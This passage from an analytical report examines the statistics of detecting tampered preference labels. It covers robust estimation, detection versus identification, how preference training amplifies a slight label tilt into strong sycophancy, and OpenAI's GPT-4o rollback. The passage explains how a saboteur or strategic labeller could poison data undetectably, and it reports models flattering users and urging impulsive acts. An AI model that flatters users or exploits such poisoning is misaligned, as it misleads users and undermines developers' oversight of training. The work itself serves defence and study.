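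Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant (2016), in *Learning from Untrusted Data*, showed that an analyst can still narrow down the possibilities. Their algorithm returns a short list of estimates and guarantees that at least one is close to the truth, an approach called list-decodable estimation. It works because bad data that resemble the clean data can't move the answer much, and the algorithm can separate bad data that differ a lot into their own cluster. Cherapanamjeri, Mohanty and Yau (2021), in *List Decodable Mean Estimation in Nearly Linear Time*, produce a list whose length is proportional to 1/α and whose best entry has an error of about σ/√α. At α = 10% that error is roughly three standard deviations, so even the best entry may be rather inaccurate.

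Choosing from the list takes a little outside information. Cherapanamjeri and colleagues need a number of trusted points proportional to log(1/α), which could mean only a handful when α is 10%. Each trusted point must certainly come from the clean distribution, and a developer can't establish that by reading an example carefully. A cover-letter comparison that reads well could equally have come from the tilted source. The developer would need to know where each example came from, or have people whose judgement is beyond dispute label a random sample from scratch.

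### How well does this describe a neural network?

Training a neural network is similar to estimating a mean. For each example, the training program calculates a gradient, a list with one number per parameter for how a small change in that parameter would affect the model's error on the example. The program then adjusts the parameters using the average gradient over a batch of examples. Examples whose gradients share a direction can shift this average just as the bad points shifted the mean, and the average has as many dimensions as the model has parameters, often billions.

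Diakonikolas and Kane describe two ways of using robust estimates in training. One replaces the average gradient at every step with a robust mean. The other, which is much faster in practice, trains normally until progress stops, filters out examples with suspicious gradients, and trains again. If the clean data's gradients have limited variance at every parameter setting, and there is enough data, both methods reach a point where the average clean gradient is at most about √ε.

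For simple models such as linear regression, this means the result is close to the best possible one, but for a neural network it means only that small changes to the parameters would hardly reduce the error on clean data. A network can have many such points, and the theorem doesn't establish which of them training will reach or how the model will behave there. Taken literally, the bound for data with limited variance also requires roughly d/ε examples, which is 700 billion for seven billion parameters and 1% contamination. The chat version of Olmo 3 had about 2.4 million. Far fewer examples could be enough if gradients vary mainly in a much smaller number of directions, but that is an additional assumption about the clean data.

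It is also hard to say how much variance clean text should have. A good training set deliberately mixes poems, computer code and medical questions, so some directions will have a large variance even without bad data. A developer may even want a small group of examples that all push the model in the same direction. The developers of the Arabic–English model added such a group of instruction pairs themselves, and a filter could easily mistake a group like that for an attack. Lecué and Lerasle similarly point out that whether an example is an outlier depends on what the analyst is estimating. They warn against cleaning data once, in advance, by a method that ignores what the data are for.

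The theory fits deliberate sabotage best, because the data then has a clean majority and a minority from a different source. If honest labellers share a preference for agreement, the bias is part of P, and a robust method will preserve it. The same is true of an accidental correlation that runs through the whole dataset, like the one in the Olmo 3 answers.

For values, there may be no true mean to recover. The 2025 work on entangled means makes an unusually weak assumption about noise, allowing each data point its own level, as when people with different degrees of knowledge rate the same product. But it still assumes that the product has one true value around which the ratings scatter. People who disagree about whether a cover letter deserves a compliment may be equally knowledgeable and want different things. An algorithm that treats the smaller group as contamination favours the larger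 group's preferences. Similarly, when Ghafouri and colleagues dropped the least consistent labellers, the majority verdict changed on many prompts.

In the cover letter example, the labels alone can't establish whether people prefer flattery. Suppose the developer believes that at most 4% of the labels come from an untrustworthy source, and 52% of all labels favour the flattering answer. Honest labellers might have split evenly while the source always chose flattery. They might instead have chosen flattery 54% of the time while the source always chose the plain answer. Or there might be no bad source, and people prefer flattery 52% of the time. Checking for unusual variance doesn't help, because the variance of the labels is 0.2496, close to the 0.25 of an even split. All three explanations would still fit after a million more comparisons from the same sources.

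## Can tampering be detectable in the whole but impossible to locate?

Suppose the developer of the cover-letter dataset does know how honest labellers split. Detection means deciding whether the dataset contains any tampered examples, while identification means working out which ones they are. A simple count can be enough for detection and still leave the developer with almost no idea which labels to remove.

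### Counting the cover letters

Suppose honest labellers choose the flattering answer half the time, and someone has tampered with 4% of the comparisons so that the flattering answer always wins in those. The flattering answer then wins 0.96 × 0.5 + 0.04, or 52%, of all comparisons.

In 5,400 untampered comparisons, the flattering answer would win about 2,700 times, with a standard deviation of about 37. A developer who flags any dataset with 2,761 or more such wins will wrongly flag an untampered one about 5% of the time. In a tampered dataset of the same size, the flattering answer wins about 2,808 times on average and reaches 2,761 wins about 90% of the time, so about 5,400 comparisons are enough to detect the tampering fairly reliably. In the full dataset of 10,000, the 5,200 wins are four standard deviations above the expected 5,000, which would happen by chance in about one in 30,000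 untampered datasets.

Identifying the tampered comparisons is much harder than detecting the tampering. Of the 5,200 comparisons that flattery won, 400 are tampered and 4,800 are honest, so each has a 7.7% chance of being tampered. Deleting them all would remove twelve honest labels for every tampered one. Deleting 400 at random would remove about 31 tampered labels and 369 honest ones. With a million comparisons, the developer could be practically certain that tampering had occurred, but each flattering win would still have a 7.7% chance of being tampered.

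Smaller amounts of tampering are harder both to detect and to locate. The number of comparisons needed for detection grows with the inverse square of the tilt, so detecting tampering takes about 21,500 comparisons when 2% of the data is affected and about 535,000 when 0.4% is. At 0.4%, a comparison won by the flattering response has only a 0.8% chance of having been tampered with.

### Higher criticism

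The same gap exists for measurements that can take any value, such as a suspicion score that a reviewer gives to each example. Donoho and Jin (2004), in *Higher criticism for detecting sparse heterogeneous mixtures*, consider n measurements and two possibilities. Either all of them follow a standard normal distribution, or a small share ε has shifted upwards by μ:

X ~ (1 − ε)N(0, 1) + εN(μ, 1).

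They describe the share and the shift with two numbers, β and r:

ε = n^(−β), μ = √(2r log n).

A larger β means rarer contamination, and a larger r means a bigger shift. They concentrate on β between 1/2 and 1, where the shifted points are too few to move the average noticeably, and r between 0 and 1, where a typical shifted point is less extreme than the largest clean ones. Whether anyone can detect the contamination then depends on whether r is above a detection boundary:

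- ρ*(β) = β − 1/2, for 1/2 < β ≤ 3/4
- ρ*(β) = (1 − √(1 − β))², for 3/4 < β < 1

As n grows, the best test above the boundary makes almost no errors, while below it no test does better than one that ignores the data. The mathematician Yuri Ingster had already found this boundary. The best test requires knowing β and r in advance, but Donoho and Jin showed that a method called higher criticism succeeds everywhere above the boundary without knowing them.

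The idea comes from the statistician John Tukey, who told a story about a young psychologist who ran 250 tests and was proud that 11 were significant at the 5% level. Chance alone would have produced 12.5. Tukey proposed testing the whole collection of results at once, and Donoho and Jin's version does this at many levels of significance:

1. For each measurement, calculate its p-value, the chance that a clean measurement would be at least as large.
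2. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest, and call the i-th one p(i).
3. A share i/n of the p-values is no larger than p(i), while clean data would give a share of about p(i). Express the difference in standard deviations: √n (i/n − p(i)) / √(p(i)(1 − p(i))).
4. Take the largest result over the smaller p-values (typically the lower half), and raise the alarm if it is above a cutoff.

*Higher Criticism for Large-Scale Inference, Especially for Rare and Weak Effects* (Donoho and Jin, 2014) reports simulations in which a cutoff of about 3.3 gives a 5% false-alarm rate for n = 125,000 measurements, if the method ignores p-values below 1/n. The cutoff rises very slowly with n.

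One of the 2004 simulations used a million measurements and shifted 1,000 of them by 2.04 standard deviations. This makes β 1/2, the edge of its range, and r 0.15, which is above the boundary of 0. A shift this weak is easiest to detect at twice its size, here 4.07. About 23 clean measurements and 21 shifted ones lie beyond that point, so the shift almost doubles the count, raising it by more than four of the count's standard deviations. In a nearly identical simulation in the 2014 review, the scores of clean and contaminated datasets were well separated.

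Identifying which 1,000 measurements were shifted is much harder. The rule that makes the fewest mistakes flags everything above 4.41. It catches about 9 shifted measurements, misses the other 991 and wrongly flags 5 clean ones, for a total of 996 mistakes. Flagging nothing would result in 1,000. To catch half of the shifted measurements, an analyst would have to discard nearly 21,000 clean ones.

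*Rare and Weak effects in Large-Scale Inference* (Jin and Ke, 2014) gives the corresponding boundaries for identification. Finding most of the shifted points requires r to be above β, and finding all of them without error requires r to be above (1 + √(1 − β))². When r lies between ρ*(β) and β, contamination can be detected but the shifted points cannot be identified. With 1,000 shifted points in a million, the two identification boundaries are shifts of about 3.7 and 9.0 standard deviations. A million clean points rarely include one above about 5.3 standard deviations, and 1,000 shifted points rarely include one more than about 3.7 below their centre, so a shift of 9.0 will usually leave a gap between the two groups. *Fundamental Limits of Exact Support Recovery in High Dimensions* (Gao and Stoev, 2018) proves that, under many kinds of dependence between measurements, no cutoff can find every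 shifted point without error when r is below the higher boundary.

Tampering is even harder to locate in the cover letters. A few shifted measurements stand out because they happen to be extreme, but a label has only two values, so every win for a flattering letter is equally suspicious.

### What the developer can learn without names

An analyst who can detect tampering may also be able to estimate how much there is. In *Estimation and confidence sets for sparse normal mixtures*, Cai, Jin and Low (2007) proved that an analyst can estimate the contaminated share wherever contamination is detectable, even where the contaminated items can't be identified. They mention an astronomical survey that looks for objects passing in front of stars. Astronomers can estimate how often this happens over a period, even though it is hard to tell whether it happened to a particular star at a particular moment.

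Their result assumes that all the bad points have shifted by the same amount. If the shifts can differ, the data can give only a lower limit on the share of bad points, because every point might have shifted by an undetectably small amount. The cover letters have the same problem, since the 4% figure assumes that the bad source always chooses flattery. If it does so only 60% of the time, it must have supplied 20% of the comparisons to produce the same 52/48 split.

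Deleting 400 flattering wins at random would restore the even split but leave about 369 tampered labels in the data. It would fully correct the bias only if the tampering were spread evenly. If someone had tampered mainly with letters from recent graduates, the dataset would still favour flattering recent graduates.

Later work extends the theory to data closer to a preference dataset. *Statistical Limits of Sparse Mixture Detection* (2021) derives detection boundaries for distributions other than the normal. *Detection boundary in sparse regression* (Ingster, Tsybakov and Verzelen, 2010) covers outcomes that depend on many features, and finds that the boundary sometimes depends on whether the analyst knows how noisy the outcomes are. For yes-or-no outcomes, *Hypothesis testing for high-dimensional sparse binary regression* (2013) shows that detection depends on both how often features occur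 and how strong their effects are. A trait that distinguishes the two answers in very few comparisons may therefore go undetected, even if it decides nearly all of those comparisons.

Tampered examples are much easier to identify when they belong to the same known group. *The Lifecycle of a Statistical Model* (2022) finds that locating the populations on which a model has begun to fail may be little harder than detecting that it has failed somewhere. Suppose 100 labellers each judged 100 cover letters. If four of them did all the tampering, each of the four would have chosen flattery all 100 times, while honest labellers would usually have chosen it between 40 and 60 times. If someone instead altered four labels from every labeller after collection, each labeller would have about 52 flattering choices and nobody would stand out. Even the first pattern is visible only if the dataset records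 who labelled what, and according to *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, the preference datasets open to analysis do not reliably record this.

### Compared with what?

The 5,200 wins are evidence of tampering only if honest labellers would have produced about 5,000. Honest labels may not split evenly, since Shapira and colleagues often found gaps in the learned reward that pushed models towards agreeing with users.

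The developer could ask trusted people to label a fresh sample and use their split as the reference, but this sample has to be large. With 1,000 trusted comparisons, the reference has a standard error of 1.6 percentage points, and a test at the 5% level would detect a two-point tilt only about 35% of the time, however large the main dataset was. To detect the tilt 90% of the time, the developer would need about 5,400 trusted comparisons and a practically unlimited main dataset, or nearly 11,000 comparisons in both the trusted sample and the main dataset.

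Choosing whom to trust may matter more than sample size. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the most inconsistent labellers, mean ratings moved by more than 13 points on a 100-point scale. Ratings are not win rates, but a similar change in the reference would obscure a two-point tilt. The reference could also go out of date. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* proposes the untested hypothesis that stressful working conditions shift many labellers' choices in the same direction. If so, a split measured one month might be wrong the next, even if everyone was honest in both.

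Research on AI-written text shows how large an error a poor reference can cause. *Monitoring AI-Modified Content at Scale* (2024) estimates what share of the peer reviews at AI conferences a language model had written or substantially changed, without classifying any single review. The method compares word frequencies in the reviews with those in reference samples of human and AI text, and finds the mixture of the two that fits best. Wu and Yao (2026), in *AI evaluation may bias perceptions*, applied a similar method to journal abstracts from 2021, before such models were in common use. With one reference for all fields and countries, the estimated AI share averaged 4.4%. It was below 1% in mathematics and physics but 17% in economics and management, where human authors already used more of the words that counted as typical of AI. Separate references for each field and country made the estimates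 much more even, but the average was still 4% to 5%. This false estimate is as large as the tampering in the cover letters.

A reference drawn from the same supplier as the main dataset wouldn't help, because it would contain the same 4% of tampered comparisons and the two splits would agree at any sample size. Some more elaborate defences fail with far less contamination. Zeng and colleagues tested a detector of altered pictures that learns from 100 supposedly clean ones. It caught 99.95% of altered pictures when all 100 were clean, but only 3.11% when one was altered. *SAGE* (2026), a newer method for cleaning training data, starts from a small set of examples that someone has independently verified as clean or poisoned, but reading can't provide that verification when the example is a close call between two cover letters.

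Developers miss even large amounts of tampering, perhaps because a reference is hard to find. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) trained reward models on preference data with some labels randomly swapped. Swapping 10% of the labels reduced accuracy on unseen comparisons by only 0.9 percentage points, a drop Wu thinks is unlikely to prompt an investigation. A statistical test using five trained models clearly detected the change. But Wu points out that such tests need either several trained models or a reference known to be clean, and that developers normally have neither.

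### Which feature to count

The count also works only because the developer already suspects flattery. A developer without a specific suspicion might test many features, such as length, hedging, humour and formality. Testing 1,000 features on clean data at a 5% false-alarm rate would produce about 50 false alarms. The usual remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the permitted false-alarm rate by the number of tests. The table shows how many comparisons each feature then needs for a 90% chance of detecting a 52/48 split.

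| Features tested | Comparisons needed for each |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5,400 |
| 100 | 13,100 |
| 1,000 | 16,800 |
| 1,000,000 | 27,300 |

The number of comparisons needed grows slowly as more features are tested, but it counts only comparisons in which the two answers differ on the feature. If they differ in one comparison out of 20, testing 1,000 features takes about 336,000 comparisons, more than the 260,000 or so in the Olmo 3 preference data. A saboteur might also target a combination of features, for example by favouring flattery only when the user mentions being a manager. There are 499,500 possible pairs of 1,000 features, and if a typical pair were relevant to one comparison in 400, testing them all would take over 10 million comparisons.

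Higher criticism can detect that many features are slightly tilted even if no single feature passes the corrected test. The developer would then know that the dataset favours some traits too much, but not which ones. Each feature also needs its own baseline, because honest people may well prefer longer or more formal answers. A developer who assumes an even split for all 1,000 features will find hundreds of real preferences and have no way to tell which of them come from tampering.

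A badly skewed dataset can pass the test if the harmful feature is not on the list. Suppose a saboteur favours answers that discourage users from seeking a second opinion. Counts of flattery, length and humour could still match their references, and a larger dataset would only make the developer more confident. Covariance filtering needs no list, but it can find only directions that its numerical description of the text includes. Tools that search language data for unexpected patterns can suggest more features to count.

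Reading examples can also reveal a problem that runs through a whole dataset. Wu recounts that UltraFeedback, a widely used preference dataset, had a scoring bug, and correcting the scores changed the preferred answer in nearly half the examples. Somebody found the bug months after release by inspecting the data by hand. A reader who notices a few odd examples can tell the developer what to count, even if reading alone would never show how common the problem is.

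### Would a perfect reviewer need statistics?

A natural objection is that all this arithmetic makes up for poor reviewing, and that a perfect reviewer would simply recognise the tampered comparisons. Some of them, yes. Let q be the chance that an honest labeller would choose the flattering answer in a particular comparison. If the tampering is spread at random, the chance that a flattering win is a tampered one is

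ε / (ε + (1 − ε)q).

With ε at 4%, this probability is 81% when only one honest person in a hundred would choose flattery, 45% when one in twenty would, and 7.7% when half would. A reviewer who knew q exactly could therefore catch a saboteur who carelessly altered comparisons where honest people rarely choose flattery. If the saboteur alters only evenly divided comparisons, even the best possible reviewer can't do better than 7.7% when 4% of those comparisons are altered, or the corresponding figure for a different share. The tampered and honest versions can have the same prompt, answers and label, so any judgement based on the example alone must treat them alike.

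Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, make a similar argument about pictures. They pasted hats onto photographs of cats in a training set, and the resulting model tended to label any picture with an added hat as a cat. But an untouched dataset can teach the same kind of shortcut, as when a tennis ball makes a model ignore the rest of a picture. They conclude that no defence can tell planted patterns from natural ones without assuming something about the data or the attack. They assume that the planted pattern has the strongest effect on the model, and their method removes the examples that contain it. If flattery were the strongest pattern in the cover letters, removing every example with a flattering answer would remove the entire dataset.

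Even a perfect reviewer needs information from outside the example to identify the 400 tampered labels, and the obvious source is the labeller who made the choice. Wu's experiments suggest that asking the labeller would not work well. Fifty people compared pairs of AI answers and then explained their choices, but in 200 cases the page presented the answer they had rejected as the one they had chosen. They noticed only 9% of these swaps. The page showed one answer at a time, and people might do better with both in view. But these participants had made their choices only moments earlier, so a secure log of the original labels would be much more reliable than labellers' memories.

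## How does a slight tilt in preference labels become a strong habit?

Tampering that moves a dataset's labels from 50/50 to 52/48 can cause a much larger shift in the model's answers. Preference training first turns the labels into scores, then pushes the model towards answers with high scores. The second step can amplify a small difference because it trains the model to score highly, not to copy the proportions in its labels.

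### From 52% of labels to 69% of answers

The earlier formula linking scores to labels is called the Bradley–Terry model. For the 52/48 split in the cover letters, it gives flattery a score lead of ln(0.52/0.48), or 0.08. Training then adjusts the model to maximize its average score minus a penalty for change. The penalty is β times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average of ln(p/p₀) over the new model's answers, where p is an answer's new probability and p₀ is its old one.

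Suppose the model can give only a flattering or a plain answer, and starts by giving each half the time. Training chooses the flattering share x that maximises

0.08x − β[x ln(x/0.5) + (1 − x) ln((1 − x)/0.5)].

The slope of this expression is zero when ln(x/(1 − x)) = 0.08/β. For any gap in score and any starting point, the same calculation gives

new odds = old odds × exp(gap/β).

With β = 0.1, a common choice, a gap of 0.08 multiplies the odds by 2.23, so a 50/50 choice becomes 69/31. If labellers had preferred flattery by 60 to 40, the gap would be 0.405 and the odds would grow 58-fold, turning a 50/50 choice into about 98/2. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) shows that the formula also holds for any two answers among many. DPO is designed to reach the same optimum.

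Because the gap is the logarithm of the odds in the labels, exp(gap/β) is those odds raised to the power 1/β. *RLVF* (2024) derives a similar power law for a related training method. A model that starts with 50% flattering answers will reproduce the split in the labels at β = 1 and exaggerate it at any smaller β. The table gives this model's share of flattering answers after training.

| Flattery's share of the labels | β = 1 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.05 |
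|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 51% | 52% | 60% | 69% |
| 52% | 52% | 54% | 69% | 83% |
| 55% | 55% | 60% | 88% | 98% |
| 60% | 60% | 69% | 98% | over 99.9% |

A second round of training on the same scores, starting from the new model, has the same effect as halving β. The result also depends on how often the model flattered before training. With β = 0.1, a model that starts out flattering 1% of the time would do so only 2.2% of the time after training on the 52/48 labels, but 37% of the time after training on 60/40 labels.

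Bhattacharjee and colleagues measured splits of about 52.5 to 47.5 and 59 to 41 in real datasets. At β = 0.1, these would become 73% and 97%. These percentages aren't forecasts, because the answers in those datasets differ in many ways besides how much they validate the user.

### Where the calculation breaks down

The calculation assumes that the scores fit the labels exactly and that training reaches the optimum, but neither is quite true. A reward model has to apply what it learns from one cover letter to others. If it memorised each label instead, nothing would limit how far apart it scored the two letters in a pair.

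Reaching the optimum can be unrealistic when answers vary in quality as well as flattery. Suppose quality is independent of flattery and adds normally distributed variation to the scores, with a standard deviation of 1. The optimum at β = 0.1 still has a 69/31 split, but its answers are on average ten standard deviations better than the original model's, and the original model would practically never write one that good. Real training will stop well before that point, with a smaller rise in flattery.

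Developers can also use a reward model without further training by generating several answers and keeping the one with the highest score. With the same spread in quality, picking the best of 16 answers raises the flattering share from 50% to only about 53.5%. If the answers differed only in flattery, a plain one would win only when all 16 were plain, which happens 1 time in 65,536. The effect of a 0.08 gap therefore depends heavily on how much other qualities affect the scores.

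Training can also go wrong in ways that the odds between two answers don't reveal. *ECHO* (2026) reports that preference training can make a model's writing collapse while the model still ranks unseen pairs of answers correctly. The cause was a shift in the model's internal state that was common to preferred and rejected answers. The training objective depends on the difference between the two answers, so it barely penalises a shift in both. Training runs with higher ranking accuracy tended to get lower ratings from an external judge (a correlation of −0.78), so a developer who checked only the ranking would have preferred some of the worse models.

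### Why one-sided errors do more harm than random ones

Random mistakes mostly weaken a preference. If labellers reverse a share e of their choices at random, a true share p becomes p + e(1 − 2p). With 20% of choices reversed, a 60/40 preference appears as 56/44, and a model trained at β = 0.1 picks the preferred option 92% of the time instead of 98%. An even split stays even, and the majority preference reverses only if labellers reverse more than half of their choices.

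One-sided errors can create a preference that nobody had. If 10,000 cover-letter labels are split 50/50, reversing 200 that favoured the plain answer produces the 52/48 split, which leads to the 69/31 habit. Reversing 200 labels at random would leave the split at 50/50, give or take about 14 labels.

Experiments with reward models are consistent with the first half of this argument. *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (2024) found that random label flips lower a reward model's confidence before they reduce its accuracy, as expected if the flips narrow the gaps between answers' scores without changing which answer scores higher. In *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), a model trained with 25% random label noise still scored 80.4% on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, while one trained on entirely random labels scored 53.2%, close to chance. The same experiments found little harm from "systematic"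 noise, but this term referred to a shift in how labellers used the rating scale. The experiments did not include labellers who favour one kind of answer.

A labelling error is one-sided if it favours a particular kind of answer. A labeller who tends to click the left-hand answer is biased, but if the answers appear in random order, that habit favours no particular kind. *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (2025) proves that such position-dependent errors are equivalent to random ones. This affects the choice of remedy, because some noise-tolerant training methods assume random errors.

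A preference that labellers share doesn't average out. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) describes labellers' tendency to favour answers the original model was already likely to give, even when the alternatives are equally correct. A perfectly estimated reward can still preserve this tendency.

The same could be true of temporary changes in how labellers feel. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* gives a hypothetical example in which people make 20% of their judgements under stress that raises their preference for some kind of answer by 15 percentage points. This shifts the whole dataset by three points, from 50/50 to 53/47, which would become 77/23 after training at β = 0.1.

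Labellers who work under the same conditions also provide less information than the same number of independent labellers. In the paper's example, 1,000 people work in groups of 200, with a correlation of 0.1 between the judgements of people in the same group. Their 1,000 judgements are then as informative as about 48 independent ones. The standard error of the measured split is about seven percentage points, so a developer would be unlikely to notice the three-point shift.

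When a trait is rare, chance can tilt the preference labels much as deliberate tampering would. If a trait separates the two answers in only 25 comparisons and honest labellers are evenly divided on it, one side will still win at least 15 of them about 42% of the time. A reward model that learned the trait from those comparisons alone would then be trained on a preference of 60/40 or more.

### Amplified sycophancy

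Shapira and colleagues work out the theory in more detail for sycophancy. They consider prompts in which the user holds a false belief, and allow scores to vary among both the agreeing and the correcting answers. Training then multiplies the odds that the model agrees by the average of exp(r/β) over the agreeing answers, divided by the same average over the correcting ones. When scores don't vary within either kind of answer, this ratio reduces to exp(gap/β).

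They also prove that, if the Bradley–Terry model fits the population's preferences, the average score of agreeing answers minus that of correcting answers equals the labellers' bias, measured as their average log-odds. When training pressure is weak (a large β), the sign of this difference determines whether sycophancy rises or falls. If the model fits imperfectly, the result still holds when the bias is large enough relative to the error. For example, if all the probabilities lie between 20% and 80% and the average error is one percentage point, the bias must exceed 0.0625. A uniform 52/48 tilt gives a bias of 0.08, which is enough, but it would fall short if the average error were two points, because the threshold would then be 0.125.

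The bias they describe is a preference for whatever the user believes, so it need not favour either side of a debate. If a dataset included equal numbers of users from each side, the winning answers could express each side's opinions equally often while the labels still trained the model to agree with everyone.

Under stronger pressure, the overall win rate and the average log-odds can both lead a developer to underestimate how much a model will flatter. Suppose nine in ten flattering cover-letter answers are tasteful and beat a plain answer 57% of the time, while the tenth is fawning and wins 5% of the time. Flattery wins 51.8% of comparisons overall, but its average log-odds are −0.04. With β = 0.1, a model that flattered 50% of the time before training would flatter 94% of the time afterwards, because training would almost eliminate the fawning answers and favour the tasteful ones.

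Weakening the penalty β can also make a model less sycophantic. In an example by Shapira and colleagues, every agreeing answer scores 1 and most corrections score 0, but a few corrections score much higher. If 1% of corrections score 3, a model that starts out equally likely to agree or correct will agree about 70% of the time at β = 1. At β = 0.1 it almost always corrects the user, because the few high-scoring corrections outweigh everything else.

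Shapira and colleagues tested how often publicly available reward models favour agreement with the user. They took factual questions to which a user had added a wrong belief or an objection, and had a language model write 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers to each. The reward models gave the agreeing answers a higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of the prompts. This share was similar for reward models with between 0.4 billion and 7 billion parameters.

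The researchers then had another model answer each prompt several times and kept the answer with the highest score. As the number of candidates grew, sycophancy rose on the prompts where the scores had favoured agreement and fell on the others, as the theory predicts. A version of that model trained with reinforcement learning was also more sycophantic than the version before it.

These results support the mechanism, but the reward models still scored corrections higher on most prompts. The measured gaps may partly reflect style, because the researchers used different instructions to generate the agreeing answers and the corrections. They did not control for length or emotional tone, and a reward model may simply give higher scores to an encouraging tone. That would still be a problem for a developer who wanted fewer compliments, but a different one from rewarding false statements.

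### When a few labels decide the result

A developer would have to remove 400 flattering wins to even out the cover letters, which is 4% of the data, the same as flattery's lead. This holds for any simple count of wins, so removing the right 0.2% of the labels erases a lead of 50.1% to 49.9%. The share is the same for a hundred comparisons or a hundred million, even though chance could hardly explain such a lead in a hundred million. No label needs to be an outlier, because each one counts as either 0 or 1.

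*An Automatic Finite-Sample Robustness Metric* (Broderick, Giordano and Meager, 2020) describes a way to find such influential points in more complicated analyses. Trying every set of four points in a dataset of 400 would take over a billion analyses. The method instead estimates how much each point affects the result, removes the points that shift it most in one direction, and repeats the analysis once without them. This can prove that a result is fragile, but the search is approximate, so it may miss some fragile results.

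One of their examples is a trial of small loans in Mexico with about 16,500 households. The estimated effect on business profits was −4.55 dollars per fortnight, with a standard error of 5.88. Removing one household changed the estimate to 0.4, and removing 15 changed it to 7.03 with a standard error of 2.55, a statistically significant gain. The original estimate was too uncertain to establish a loss, so the change of sign is less surprising than the significant gain. Broderick and colleagues show that this fragility can occur even when the statistical model is exactly right and the data have no gross outliers. It arises when the effect is small compared with the variation between data points, and collecting more data of the same kind doesn't remove it.

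Preference data can be even more fragile. Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, applied the method to public leaderboards that use the Bradley–Terry model to rank AI models. On Chatbot Arena, removing 2 of 57,477 human votes changed which of two versions of GPT-4 came first, and removing three changed the top five. When a language model supplied the judgements, removing 9 of 49,938 changed first place. MT-bench, which has expert judges and carefully written questions, was much sturdier. Changing first place there required removing 92 of 3,355 human votes.

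In both of the decisive votes on Chatbot Arena, one of the GPT-4 versions lost to a model ranked 43rd or 45th, and a strong AI judge rated the choices atypical. In the Bradley–Terry model, a vote's pull on the scores equals the probability of the opposite result, so a loss that had a 5% chance of happening pulls almost twice as hard as a loss between equals. A reviewer might have noticed that these preferences were odd, but couldn't have known without the rest of the data that they would decide first place.

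Two labels can change which response ranks first, but they barely change the behavior of a model trained with a penalty, because that training responds gradually to small differences. At β = 0.1, a 50.1/49.9 split leads to flattery about 51% of the time, and the reverse split leads to about 49%. A handful of labels matters most when a developer uses a close vote to choose between two models or two versions of a dataset, because the developer then adopts everything that distinguishes the winner.

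### What one strategic labeller can do

Labellers who want to influence a model can exaggerate their preferences without choosing answers they dislike. In a hypothetical project with 40 labellers, as in Ouyang and colleagues' project, each person labels an equal share of the cover letters. Together, 39 of them choose flattery half the time, and the other has a mild preference for it. If that person labels honestly and chooses flattery 60% of the time, a model trained with β = 0.1 will flatter 52.5% of the time. If the same person always chooses flattery, the figure rises to 62%. The labeller might honestly have made any one of the extra choices.

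*Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) describes earlier work that traces the incentive to misreport preferences to how reward learning combines them across people. Reward learning implicitly uses the Borda count, a voting rule that gives an option a point for every other option a voter ranks below it. Under this rule, voters can help their favorite option by ranking a strong rival lower than their true preferences would place it.

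The theoretical worst case is much more serious than the cover letters suggest. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) studies labellers who each have their own view of what makes a good answer and may misreport it to influence the result. A training method is strategyproof if no labeller can gain by misreporting. The paper proves that two existing methods designed for labellers with diverse preferences are not strategyproof, and that under one of them a single strategic labeller can make the result almost arbitrarily bad for the group.

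A labeller can turn a slight tilt into a strong habit by exaggerating a preference for a feature that nobody cares about. Suppose the answers the labeller likes happen to contain semicolons. If the labeller pretends to care intensely about semicolons, the model will learn to use more of them and so give more of the answers the labeller likes. The other labels won't counteract this because nobody else has a view on semicolons.

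Preventing all such manipulation can mean losing much of the benefit to labellers. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, any strategyproof method achieves at most 1/k of the best possible benefit to k labellers. For 40 labellers, that is 2.5%. The proof uses a classic theorem about voting, which implies that a strategyproof method must either always follow one particular labeller or only ever choose between the same two options. Following one labeller can be terrible for everybody else, and choosing between two options is useless if both are bad.

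The result depends on labellers being able to exaggerate how strongly they prefer an answer. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) shows that if labellers can misreport which answer they prefer but not how strongly, RLHF approaches a strategyproof rule that settles each issue by a separate vote. Ordinary preference labels don't prevent exaggeration, because labellers can show a strong preference by making the same choice every time.

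Kleine Buening and colleagues also propose a compromise that leaves labellers only a small incentive to misreport. Their method estimates each labeller's preferences separately and takes the median for each feature, so one person's exaggeration can't move the result far. It then chooses the model that does best under the most pessimistic estimates consistent with the data. The incentive is guaranteed to be small only if each labeller's preferences are a weighted sum of known features and training can adjust each feature independently. For example, training would have to be able to make a model more flattering without also making it more long-winded.

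Even then, the method needs a great deal of data. With d features, k labellers and n labels from each, the guaranteed limit on the error has two parts, which grow like √(d/k) and k√(d/n). Adding labellers reduces the first part but increases the second. With ten features and 40 labellers, the first part is 0.5, and reducing the second to 0.1 would take about 1.6 million labels from each person. This estimate leaves out constants and assumes that the labels cover the possible answers well. The method might do much better in practice than its guarantee. It also needs a record of who labelled what.

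## Has ordinary, curated data changed a model's values?

A model can pick up an unwanted habit even when nobody is trying to influence it. In the best-known case, OpenAI withdrew a ChatGPT update trained partly on users' ratings.

### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI finished releasing the update to GPT-4o on Friday 25 April 2025, and by Sunday its staff could see that something was wrong. Besides flattering people, the model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. On Sunday night OpenAI changed the system prompt (the instructions a model receives before a conversation), which reduced much of the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version.

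OpenAI published two explanations. The first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, from 29 April, is short and confident. It says the company had "focused too much on short-term feedback", which made the model overly supportive and disingenuous. The second, from 2 May, is more cautious. In it, OpenAI says it believes that changes involving user feedback, memory and fresher data together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. The company had seen the memory feature make sycophancy worse in some cases but had no evidence that it did so broadly.

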